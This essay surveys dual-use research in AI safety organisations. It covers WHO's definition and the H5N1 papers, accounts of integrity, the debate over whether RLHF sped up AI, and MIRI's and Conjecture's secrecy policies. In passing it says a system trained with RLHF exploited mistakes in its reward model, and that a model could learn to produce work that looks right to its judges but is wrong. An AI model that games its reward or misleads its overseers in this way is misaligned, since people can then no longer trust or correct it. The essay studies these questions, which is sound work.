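# Dual-use research inside safety-focused organisations: when to do it, whom to trust with it, and whom it serves

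## What dual-use research is and what integrity asks of those who do it

Dual-use research is research meant to do good whose results could also cause harm. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, produces a fair amount of it. For example, researchers who want to know whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon have to write questions about biological weapons. If they publish those questions with the answers, they publish part of the instructions for making one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, describes how the makers of WMDP, a test of this kind, filtered out sensitive content before release. The remaining questions test whether a model can recall hazardous facts, but not whether a model with tools could carry out a plan of many steps. That is arguably the more worrying ability, and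 a test for it would be more dangerous to share.

Many nonprofits, institutes and companies that say they aim to reduce large-scale risks from AI do dual-use research. People in and around these organisations disagree about whether they should do it, whom to trust with it, and whom it serves.

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. By this definition, a system that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned. Some writers define alignment more strictly. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, requires that a system's objectives and behaviour stay acceptably compatible with human values even under worst-case and adversarial conditions. Capabilities are what the system is able to do, whatever anyone uses it for.

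### A term from biology

The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) provides the standard definition of "dual-use research of concern", which is research with peaceful and beneficial aims that "could easily be misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification". The words "no, or only minor, modification" matter because almost any knowledge can be used to do harm with enough further effort, and they limit the definition to research that would need little. WHO wrote the framework for the life sciences but considers its principles applicable to other fields.

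The term was slow to catch on. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, proposed a framework for overseeing such research in 2007, but according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* the proposal received no official response for more than four years. That changed with two draft papers on H5N1, a bird flu that had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it but did not pass from person to person. Two groups had mutated the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for humans. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Ron Fouchier, who led one of the groups, calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

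In late 2011, the board advised the journals to publish the papers without certain details that someone could misuse (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). In March 2012, it reversed its position and supported publishing both revised papers in full, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. The dispute drew worldwide attention, and the US government began writing rules for reviewing such experiments.

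The board was arguing about text, and text can be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. WHO distinguishes a hazard, which has the potential to do harm, from a risk, which also depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. People can agree that a paper is a hazard and still disagree widely about the risk, which is one possible explanation for the 12–6 vote.

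AI safety researchers use "dual-use" more broadly than WHO does. WHO defines dual-use research by its potential for intentional misuse, and treats accidents mostly as a separate matter of biosafety. AI safety research can also do harm without misuse or accidents, by making powerful systems arrive sooner.

### Three routes from safety research to harm

That last possibility, in which safety research speeds up AI capabilities as a side effect, is called capability spillover. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey of research priorities in AI reliability and security, worried that work on forecasting future capabilities would enable advances in dual-use capabilities that offset its safety benefits. Whether a project is worth doing then depends on its dual-use ratio, which compares how much it improves the chance of safe AI with how much it speeds up AI.

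Safety research can also produce instructions for misuse. An attacker can use a list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, even if it was compiled so that a company could repair them. This kind of dual use is the closest to that of the bird flu papers, and the test questions about biological weapons are another example of it.

The remaining route is stronger control for a bad principal (the person, company or state whose wishes an AI system serves). Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that the techniques that stop a chatbot from giving out bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing historical facts or political opinions. The problem in such a case is the person's choice of what the chatbot should refuse, since the alignment method works and nothing has leaked.

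The remedies differ by route. Secrecy is the obvious answer to dangerous instructions. It does less against spillover, since a company that keeps a method to itself can still use it to build stronger systems. Secrecy may do nothing against a bad principal, or may make things worse, because the people who hold the secret could be the ones to worry about.

### Why outsiders can't simply look

It is hard for outsiders to judge whether an organisation handles hazardous research well, because the organisation can't safely show them everything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that details about particular pathogens or weak safeguards could do harm if outside evaluators misused or leaked them. It suggests redaction, non-disclosure agreements, and restricting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security. All of these measures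 give access to a few people, and everyone else has to trust what those people report.

Outside checking also seems to be rare where secrecy is no obstacle. Navaie coded ten published alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The finding is tentative because the sample was small and had a single coder. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from zero to 27.8%, but independent verification would be uncommon even at the top of that range.

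Outsiders also cannot assume that researchers know when they are handling something dangerous. Biologists have had more practice at this than AI researchers, but WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) still warns that many life scientists may not recognise the dual-use potential of their own work. There is also no international standard for weighing the risks of such research against its benefits.

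Published commitments help up to a point. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a commentary on the AI company Anthropic's safety policy, observes that the company can change the policy whenever it likes, so "the central principle is trust". Outsiders must therefore judge an organisation by its character and the checks it accepts. They look for adherence to integrity norms, which are the expectations that an organisation is honest about its work, keeps its commitments, accepts scrutiny and holds to its principles under pressure.

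### Two accounts of integrity

Two essays, neither of them about dual-use research, try to make the idea of integrity precise enough to use. *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, addresses people who judge actions by their consequences and might therefore break a promise whenever they expect that to turn out better. Christiano also judges actions by their consequences, but when he imagines taking an action, he pretends that taking it causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would. He therefore weighs breaking a promise as if the other person had known he would break it, and passing on a friend's secret as if the friend had never told him.

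On Christiano's account, integrity still matters in hidden research, even though bad behaviour there is unlikely to be discovered. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of catching Bob behaving badly, and Bob loses an amount L of trust if caught. His expected loss is 0.5L. If the chance drops to 5%, his expected loss would drop to 0.05L if Alice reacted the same way. But Christiano expects her to react about ten times as strongly, which brings the expected loss back to 0.05 × 10L = 0.5L. He has three reasons for this. A punishment that is rarely imposed must be heavier to deter. Alice has seen a tenth as many such cases, so she learns more from each one. And people treat cheating when someone seems safe from discovery as especially good evidence of that person's real character.

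The factor of ten is a guess about how people react, though, and if the true factor is lower, concealment is worthwhile. One reader commenting on *Integrity for consequentialists* doubted that people's judgements of deceit depend much on how likely the deceiver was to be caught.

Christiano also makes an exception that is important for secret research. He says he will probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself give away what he wants to keep back. For someone guarding an information hazard, that exception could cover exactly the questions an outsider most needs answered. A commenter suggested refusing some harmless questions too, so that a refusal reveals nothing. This is a good suggestion, and an organisation could adopt it as policy. Six years after writing the essay, Christiano still broadly endorsed it, but with less conviction about the whole subject and more sympathy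 for moral norms that don't rest on consequences.

That shift partly answers a complaint in *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022). People trust an organisation more when they think it avoids bad behaviour because it is wrong than when they suspect it is protecting its public image. They may be just as wary of someone whose integrity depends on a calculation, since the calculation could one day favour behaving badly.

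Oliver Habryka's *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* (2019) focuses more on the risk of self-deception. Habryka works on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. He once thought a community should give power to whoever reasons best. He came to believe that people see accurately where their incentives reward accuracy, and that positions of power tend to come with strong incentives for other things. Highly competent people in power therefore often have less accurate beliefs than competent people without it. If that's right, a leader could apply Christiano's rule sincerely and still get the consequences wrong.

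Habryka defines integrity as "acting in accordance with your stated beliefs", and accountability as the outside pressure that makes people do what they said they would. He thinks organisations go wrong by trying to answer to "the public". Somebody misunderstands a statement, the organisation says less, the misunderstandings multiply, and eventually the organisation speaks only through a press office. He would rather have a small group that the organisation trusts, such as auditors or a nonprofit board, examine its actions closely in a way that a wider audience can follow. If the group is too small or too like-minded, nobody in it will notice when the organisation's actions don't match its words.

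Auditing suits hazardous research well because an auditor can read what the public can't. It is weaker when an organisation picks its own auditor, because it can pick a friend, and many people in AI safety know each other. Habryka also cautions critics that people who are punished every time they depart from a stated principle will cling to principles that the evidence has overturned. An AI company that rewrites its safety commitments may be learning or backsliding, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

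### The argument from trustworthiness

Safety-focused organisations that do hazardous work usually justify it with some version of the following argument. Each of its premises is harder to defend in some cases.

1. The research is hazardous. Learning from human feedback, a safety method that also improved commercial products, tests how large the hazard is and whether anyone can measure it.
2. Someone must do the research if AI is to be safe, or someone will do it anyway. Researchers who deliberately build harmful models in order to study them say the work is necessary, and so does Resolution, an organisation that plans to have AI systems do alignment research. Safety researchers who take jobs at Anthropic often lean on the thought that the company's models, or a competitor's, will exist regardless.
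3. The research is safer in careful hands than in careless ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Conjecture, which kept research secret by default, test whether that sort of care helps. The use of alignment methods for censorship tests what a developer's care is worth once other people have the methods.
4. This organisation is careful. A job offer that Resolution made and then withdrew bears on this, and so does Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which tests a company's principles under pressure from a government.
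5. So this organisation may do the research.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if every premise is true. If others will do the work anyway, a careful newcomer helps only by displacing a careless group or by making the work itself safer. Otherwise, it just adds another group doing the same work. If someone must do the work, that is a reason to do it even when nobody else would, but the fact that someone will do it is only a reason to do it first or better, and that reason disappears if the others stop.

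The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of the inevitability argument. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it and push the research along faster, so adding up the outcomes favours taking the job. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) summarises Williams's objection, which is that this reasoning makes people answerable for what others do, and that nobody can think like that and keep their integrity.

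Williams uses "integrity" to mean living by one's own deepest commitments, while Christiano uses it to mean being someone others would be glad to have dealt with if they knew what he was like. A safety researcher could tell everyone, "I build dangerous things because somebody worse would build them otherwise", and easily pass Christiano's test. George could say the same about the weapons laboratory, but Williams's objection to his taking the job would still stand.

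## Learning from human feedback: a safety method that also improved products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers developed the method, and companies then used it to turn raw language models into products, so it is the usual example in arguments about capability spillover. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) calls it "the poster child" for safety work that other people would also like to use.

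### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. For most other tasks, somebody has to write a formula, and a system can often satisfy the formula without doing what anyone wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings. They thought the same difficulty lay behind the fear that AI systems will pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

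Their method learns the reward from people instead. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The system acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour with a higher predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices people have made so far.

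The reward model gives every clip a score. If clip A scores a and clip B scores b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Two options with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. The gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one beats the other in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. Because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, the team also assumed that they choose at random 10% of the time.

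The method needed little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours of their time was enough for most of the tasks, which involved Atari games and simulated robots. With about an hour of feedback, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a formula. They had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training, because otherwise the system exploited mistakes in the reward model. The system learns to produce whatever the reward model predicts people will like, which may not be good for them.

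### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The 2017 team came mostly from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. Paul Christiano, whose essay on integrity appeared earlier, tells the story in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if someone did. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start on the harder problems. He considered simulating the human feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

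Christiano wanted to move on to language models quickly, but a first attempt in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished an initial project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and polished the method until it seemed ready for production. Some team members began applying it to OpenAI's products, so the safety researchers did much of the product engineering themselves.

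In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

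The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These are safety gains, since a model that ignores instructions or invents facts isn't doing what its users intend. Customers also want these improvements, and a company that can satisfy them with a model a hundredth the size needs far less computing power.

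In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods on conversations (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. It also attributed some of ChatGPT's faults to the training, such as long-windedness, because the trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Two weeks earlier, Meta had released a chatbot called Galactica and withdrawn it after complaints that it made up historical events. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* points out that both bots ran on the same underlying technology, and that OpenAI had refined its own with human feedback. Comparing two products isn't a controlled experiment, but the contrast helps explain why people began to credit a safety method with starting the chatbot boom.

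### The dispute over its effect

Christiano still stands behind the work. He thinks it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has put the basic solutions into practice, and that people learn more about a method's failures by building it than by arguing about it. More ambitious proposals also use the same parts, such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, and the use of AI assistants to help people evaluate answers too hard for them to check alone.

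Christiano's "wild guess" is that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Writing shortly after ChatGPT's release, he considered RLHF a minor factor in AI companies' revenue because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He compares holding back useful alignment methods to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public opposes them.

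Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he guessed that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more of the credit to the free chat interface and to the fact that the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

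Some of this is a factual question about how much RLHF adds to imitation. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a baseline that had only imitated written examples. That is a bigger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. However, OpenAI had since found a better kind of imitation, in which a model learns from its own outputs that reviewers rated highest. Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF beat this method only modestly.

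Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, in which case it might show what ChatGPT would have been like without the method. Another replied that Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't, so Microsoft may have trained it badly. Sydney is therefore weak evidence of how much RLHF improved ChatGPT. RLHF probably mattered more to the product than Christiano allowed, but nobody has worked out how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how much from the interface.

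Habryka and Christiano moved closer to agreement once they compared numbers. Habryka had been counting $200–500 billion of AI investment a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the new money went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF.

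Other critics focus more on the benefits. *Dual-useness is a ratio* argues that RLHF helps a lot with the kind of alignment that companies need in order to sell AI, but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) from killing everyone. The main reason is that RLHF depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. A model could then learn to produce work that looks right to its judges but is wrong.

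Christiano agrees that simple RLHF will run into this difficulty and may be totally unworkable because of it, but he disputes that it leads nowhere. His defence depends on the follow-up research, and he concedes that methods such as debate only started working with language models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on other approaches. He calls this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

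### The dual-use ratio

Most of these people agree that RLHF improved both safety and products, so asking which kind of research it is doesn't get far. *Dual-useness is a ratio* recommends looking at the dual-use ratio instead. The essay gives no formula, but a simple one makes the idea easier to use:

net effect = gain in the chance of success − c × months of acceleration

"Success" here means that powerful AI arrives without a catastrophe, and c is how much the chance of success falls for each month sooner that AI arrives. Losing a month might matter because it gives safety researchers, governments and everyone else less time to prepare.

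As an invented example, suppose c is 0.3 percentage points per month. Method A adds 2 points to the chance of success and speeds AI up by 4 months, so its net effect is 2 − 0.3 × 4 = +0.8 points. Method B adds 0.5 points and speeds AI up by 3 months, for a net effect of 0.5 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.4 points. Method A is the better project even though it causes more acceleration, because it adds 0.5 points per month of acceleration, while method B adds only about 0.17. A method is worth having when this ratio is higher than c.

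A project with a good ratio can still be unimportant, because a tiny improvement with almost no acceleration can have an excellent ratio and hardly any effect. People also disagree about c. Method A would be harmful if c were 0.6, and method B would be beneficial if c were 0.1. So two researchers can agree on everything about a method and still disagree on whether to develop it.

Christiano's arguments imply a low c, at least for the years when he did the work. He expects that if safety researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced faster, more abrupt progress. He also thinks that most of the effective safety work will happen once systems are close to being dangerous, and that little of it happened in a typical week of 2018. He estimates that these effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay. One commenter on his essay objected that it would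 be even better to delay and then decide together not to rush.

Under the invented value of 0.3, Christiano's few days of acceleration would lower the chance of success by about 0.03 points, and half of Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks would lower it by about 0.3 to 0.55 points. RLHF was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than that, and it is very hard to say whether it did. The same comparison applies to Resolution's plan to automate alignment research, which could speed up other AI research too.

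Both inputs are guesses, and the person making them often wants to do the research. *Dual-useness is a ratio* predicts that people who join an AI company to work on alignment will usually look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to let them tell their acquaintances a positive story about it. It also predicts that people who drop their own ideas easily will do better, because they can keep looking.

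### "Others would have done it anyway"

People most often defend a poor ratio by saying that the acceleration would have happened anyway. If others would have developed the method a little later, the organisation is responsible only for the difference. This principle is sound, but it also limits the credit the organisation can take for the method's benefits.

Take method B again, and suppose that only a quarter of the acceleration is the organisation's doing, because competitors would have caused the rest.

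| What is counted for method B | Gain (points) | Acceleration (months) | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.5 | 3 | −0.4 |
| A quarter of the acceleration, all of the gain | 0.5 | 0.75 | about +0.28 |
| A quarter of both | 0.125 | 0.75 | −0.1 |

Discounting only the acceleration turns a harmful project into a beneficial one, but discounting the gain by the same proportion as well reduces the harm without ever making the project beneficial. If the organisation is responsible for 25% of the acceleration, it would have to be responsible for more than 45% of the gain for method B to be beneficial overall.

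The organisation's safety findings may be harder to replace than its contribution to products, since a competitor might have built the same commercial method without studying how it fails. But that claim needs its own argument, which is easy to skip. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the organisation, so someone who wants the project to go ahead can attribute only a small fraction of the harm to the organisation and forget to estimate what fraction of the benefit to attribute to it.

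Habryka says he saw something like this happen. People who worked on RLHF had told him earlier that their work made a real difference and plausibly wouldn't happen otherwise. If so, they couldn't also excuse its side effects by saying that someone else would have caused them. Another commenter on Christiano's essay argued that the safety researchers' work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have.

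The dilemma is too simple because, as Christiano replied, most science has its effect mainly by making things happen sooner and in a different way. Developing RLHF two years early could give safety researchers a two-year start on its flaws and also give companies a two-year start on chatbots, and someone still has to weigh one against the other. Christiano thought it unrealistic to hope that nobody would think of RLHF and so nobody would use it.

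The historical evidence gives some support to each side. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of work on learning from human ratings and rankings, going back to at least 2009, and said that their basic approach followed two papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make it work at a larger scale. That suggests somebody else would eventually have developed RLHF. But Habryka noted that about a year and a half after GPT-3, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up RLHF, and he didn't count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation.

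*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues that a few safety researchers can make a difference even among the hundreds of thousands of people working on AI. Its example is robustness, the ability of a model to cope with unusual inputs. About 50 papers on robustness in deep learning appeared at a major conference in 2022, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that year's total. Safety researchers also choose the versions of a problem that matter most for very advanced AI, which leaves them with perhaps ten real competitors. Ten is a guess, but people who think further ahead than everyone else can't assume that everyone else was about to do the same thing.

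The reply has another weakness when several organisations use it at once. Suppose three companies could each develop a method, and each would do so if the other two held back. Each can truthfully say its own restraint would change nothing. Yet together they are responsible for all of the acceleration, and an agreement among them could have prevented it.

### When safety makes systems more useful

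Some researchers think it's a mistake to treat the improvement in products as a drawback. They start from the alignment tax, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This can include developers' time, computing power or lost performance. For example, RLHF made Ouyang and colleagues' model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though they removed much of the loss by mixing in some of the model's original training.

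*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), by the company AE Studio, argues that aligning a system could make it more capable, whereas the usual view is that alignment can at best leave capability unchanged. Its main example is RLHF, which it says all the major AI companies adopted because they needed it to compete, whether or not they cared about safety. It also quotes a 2022 finding by Anthropic that alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

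This is a serious argument, because a safety method that nobody uses has no benefit. If companies are going to build ever more capable AI anyway, it's better that the most capable systems are also the safest. In the formula, adoption by every developer could raise the gain enough to outweigh the acceleration. AE Studio also surveyed over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed with the claim that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work than their colleagues actually were. The survey is useful evidence of the field's opinions but weak evidence about whether such work should be done, since many alignment researchers would have to change jobs if it shouldn't.

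Critics dispute whether RLHF's alignment tax is negative. A commenter on AE Studio's post pointed out that a company could use RLHF to reward only helpfulness, not harmlessness. The resulting model would probably be at least as capable and would refuse less. So although RLHF makes a model more useful than no training, the safety part may still make it less useful than it could be. AE Studio answered that refusals are a small part of what RLHF changes, and that it improves safety and capability together.

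A second commenter raises a harder objection, that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while safe superhuman AI remains more difficult to build than the dangerous kind. AE Studio accepts this distinction and says it isn't celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. It also admits that RLHF probably won't scale to much more advanced systems. If that's right, RLHF, the best example of a negative alignment tax, shows that companies will adopt a method that makes money, but not that such a method will protect anyone once AI is much more advanced.

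The scientist Michael Nielsen goes further in *ASI existential risk* (2025), arguing that alignment methods would be a problem even if they worked on superintelligence. In his view, they make AI more acceptable to customers, governments and the media, which hastens a world where many people have access to enormous destructive power. Militaries, intelligence agencies and criminals can then adapt the same techniques to build systems with fewer restraints. He would rather see people strengthen governance and defences outside AI companies. He acknowledges that he doesn't have a complete plan for this, and he hasn't shown that slower progress on alignment would give governments the time they need.

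### Doubts about the categories

"Safety research" and "capabilities research" may not be useful categories. *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess system whose programmer intends it to win. If the system wins more often, it is both more aligned and more capable. TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people who argue about the categories often really want to know whether someone is a good person for doing the research.

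Richard Ngo makes the most developed version of this case in *Defining alignment research* (2024). He argues that alignment and capabilities are properties of AI systems and are hard to use as categories of research. Important discoveries tend to have uses nobody foresaw. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches, for example, led to principles that govern all life. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. And most machine learning research fits neither category, since it improves performance on some narrow task and has little bearing on AGI.

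Ngo would judge research by its approach instead. He favours studying a model's worst behaviour over its average behaviour, and explaining what happens inside a model over only describing what it does. Ordinary scaling (building bigger models) does badly on both counts. RLHF does only slightly better, because it is engineering with some focus on bad cases. This assessment seems about right, since RLHF made chatbots politer without explaining why they misbehave.

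One reader broadly agreed with Ngo but wanted more criteria, including whether a method would still work where even one failure would be unacceptable. Someone who prefers the dual-use ratio could object that none of these criteria measures the harm. A deep explanation of how models work could help people build better ones. Ngo acknowledges that techniques for looking inside models can also make them behave more capably. He might answer that nobody can estimate the ratio in advance either, which is why he wants rules of thumb.

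His own examples show that those rules are not fully reliable. The research that fits them best is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. It is far from any product, but MIRI, which did much of this work, kept it secret because it thought the work might also advance capabilities.

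## MIRI and Conjecture: keeping research secret by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In November 2018, MIRI, then based in Berkeley, California, announced that it would stop publishing most of its results. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, no other AI research organisation had gone so far. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step would at least provide data on what happens when an organisation does this.

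### MIRI's reasons

MIRI called its new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Researchers would keep results inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. This reversed the usual practice in science, where researchers publish a result unless they have a reason to withhold it.

In much of this research, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all modern AI systems by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors. MIRI expected systems built this way to be too opaque to align. It also continued its older work on agent foundations, some of which it still published. It wanted both lines of research to produce "deconfusion", which Nate Soares, its executive director, described as being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.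 He gave infinity as an example. At ten, he couldn't see how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, which had also confused the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he understood it, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had found.

Soares didn't know whether better concepts for alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. He thought MIRI's insights might be like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound so that users know how large the error could be. Inventing interval arithmetic doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI should share insights of that kind as widely as possible. But the insights might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of methods that can. In that case, publishing them might do harm. He thought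 it very difficult to tell in advance which comparison would fit, so he wanted to delay publication, perhaps for a long time.

Soares's more unusual reason for keeping research secret by default was that it would help researchers think freely. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about alignment might lead to an idea about capabilities five or ten years later, and many of them, including Soares, noticed themselves flinching from ideas they hadn't yet checked for safety. If they considered only ideas that were fine to share with everybody, they would rule out everything that was only probably safe, which might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. MIRI had tried closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room without a long and irritating process, and researchers reported thinking more freely there. The new policy let them have an idea, discuss it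 with colleagues, and decide later whether it was safe to tell anyone else.

This is a believable account of self-censorship, but the retreats are weak evidence that secrecy helped. People at a retreat also get away from their other work and spend all day with colleagues. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved into shared houses in quieter areas, and MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports surprisingly large benefits. Their research was already secret before the move, so secrecy can't explain the improvement.

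Some of MIRI's other reasons had little to do with danger. Soares compared its work to the journals of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations of electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations, and MIRI wanted to spend its time on research instead of writing up its equivalent of the journals for them. Saving time is a good reason to publish less, but it doesn't justify a rule against sharing.

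MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers and to raise money. It also expected to get less outside feedback and to help other researchers less, but it still thought its research would go significantly faster overall.

MIRI allowed exceptions to its default of secrecy. Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with MIRI that his research would stay public by default, because he thought safety research depended on working with the rest of the field. He would still check for possible harm before publishing. One commenter on his announcement understood MIRI's policy to mean that a project's members could publish without any bureaucracy if they all thought the work should obviously be public. On this reading, the policy mainly protected researchers from pressure to publish when they had doubts.

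### How the secret research turned out

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main effort. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

Most research this ambitious fails, so it would be unfair to blame secrecy for this failure without more evidence. But Soares said he lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, and the secrecy policy was supposed to speed it up. If the theory was wrong, outside critics might also have found the flaw sooner. MIRI gave no technical account of what went wrong, so other researchers could spend years on the same approach and fail the same way. Clark's experiment therefore produced much less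 data than he might have hoped, because outsiders know that the research failed but can't work out why.

MIRI still raised money while keeping its research secret by default. It received more than $6 million in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

In 2018, Soares stressed that MIRI was aiming only at research progress and was not trying to influence anyone. In 2023, MIRI changed its strategy and put policy and public communication ahead of research, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hope that governments would act. MIRI now described candid communication as a good default, by which it meant candour about how dangerous it thinks AI is. That is compatible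 with keeping technical results private, and its strategy update doesn't mention the 2018 nondisclosure policy. MIRI did plan to expand its research team so that it could communicate its results better.

### Conjecture's three labels

Conjecture was a for-profit alignment company in London with about $10 million from venture capitalists. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built freely available models like GPT-3. Conjecture was much more guarded. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as code or techniques that train neural networks faster. The policy applies even to techniques that others have already published. Staff could not reveal that Conjecture was using such a technique, or was even interested in it, because the news could draw attention to it.

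Every project got one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list, which always includes the infohazard coordinator | All project members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Particular groups, such as all of Conjecture or another safety organisation | All project members agree to make it public, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
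| Public | Anyone | Nothing |

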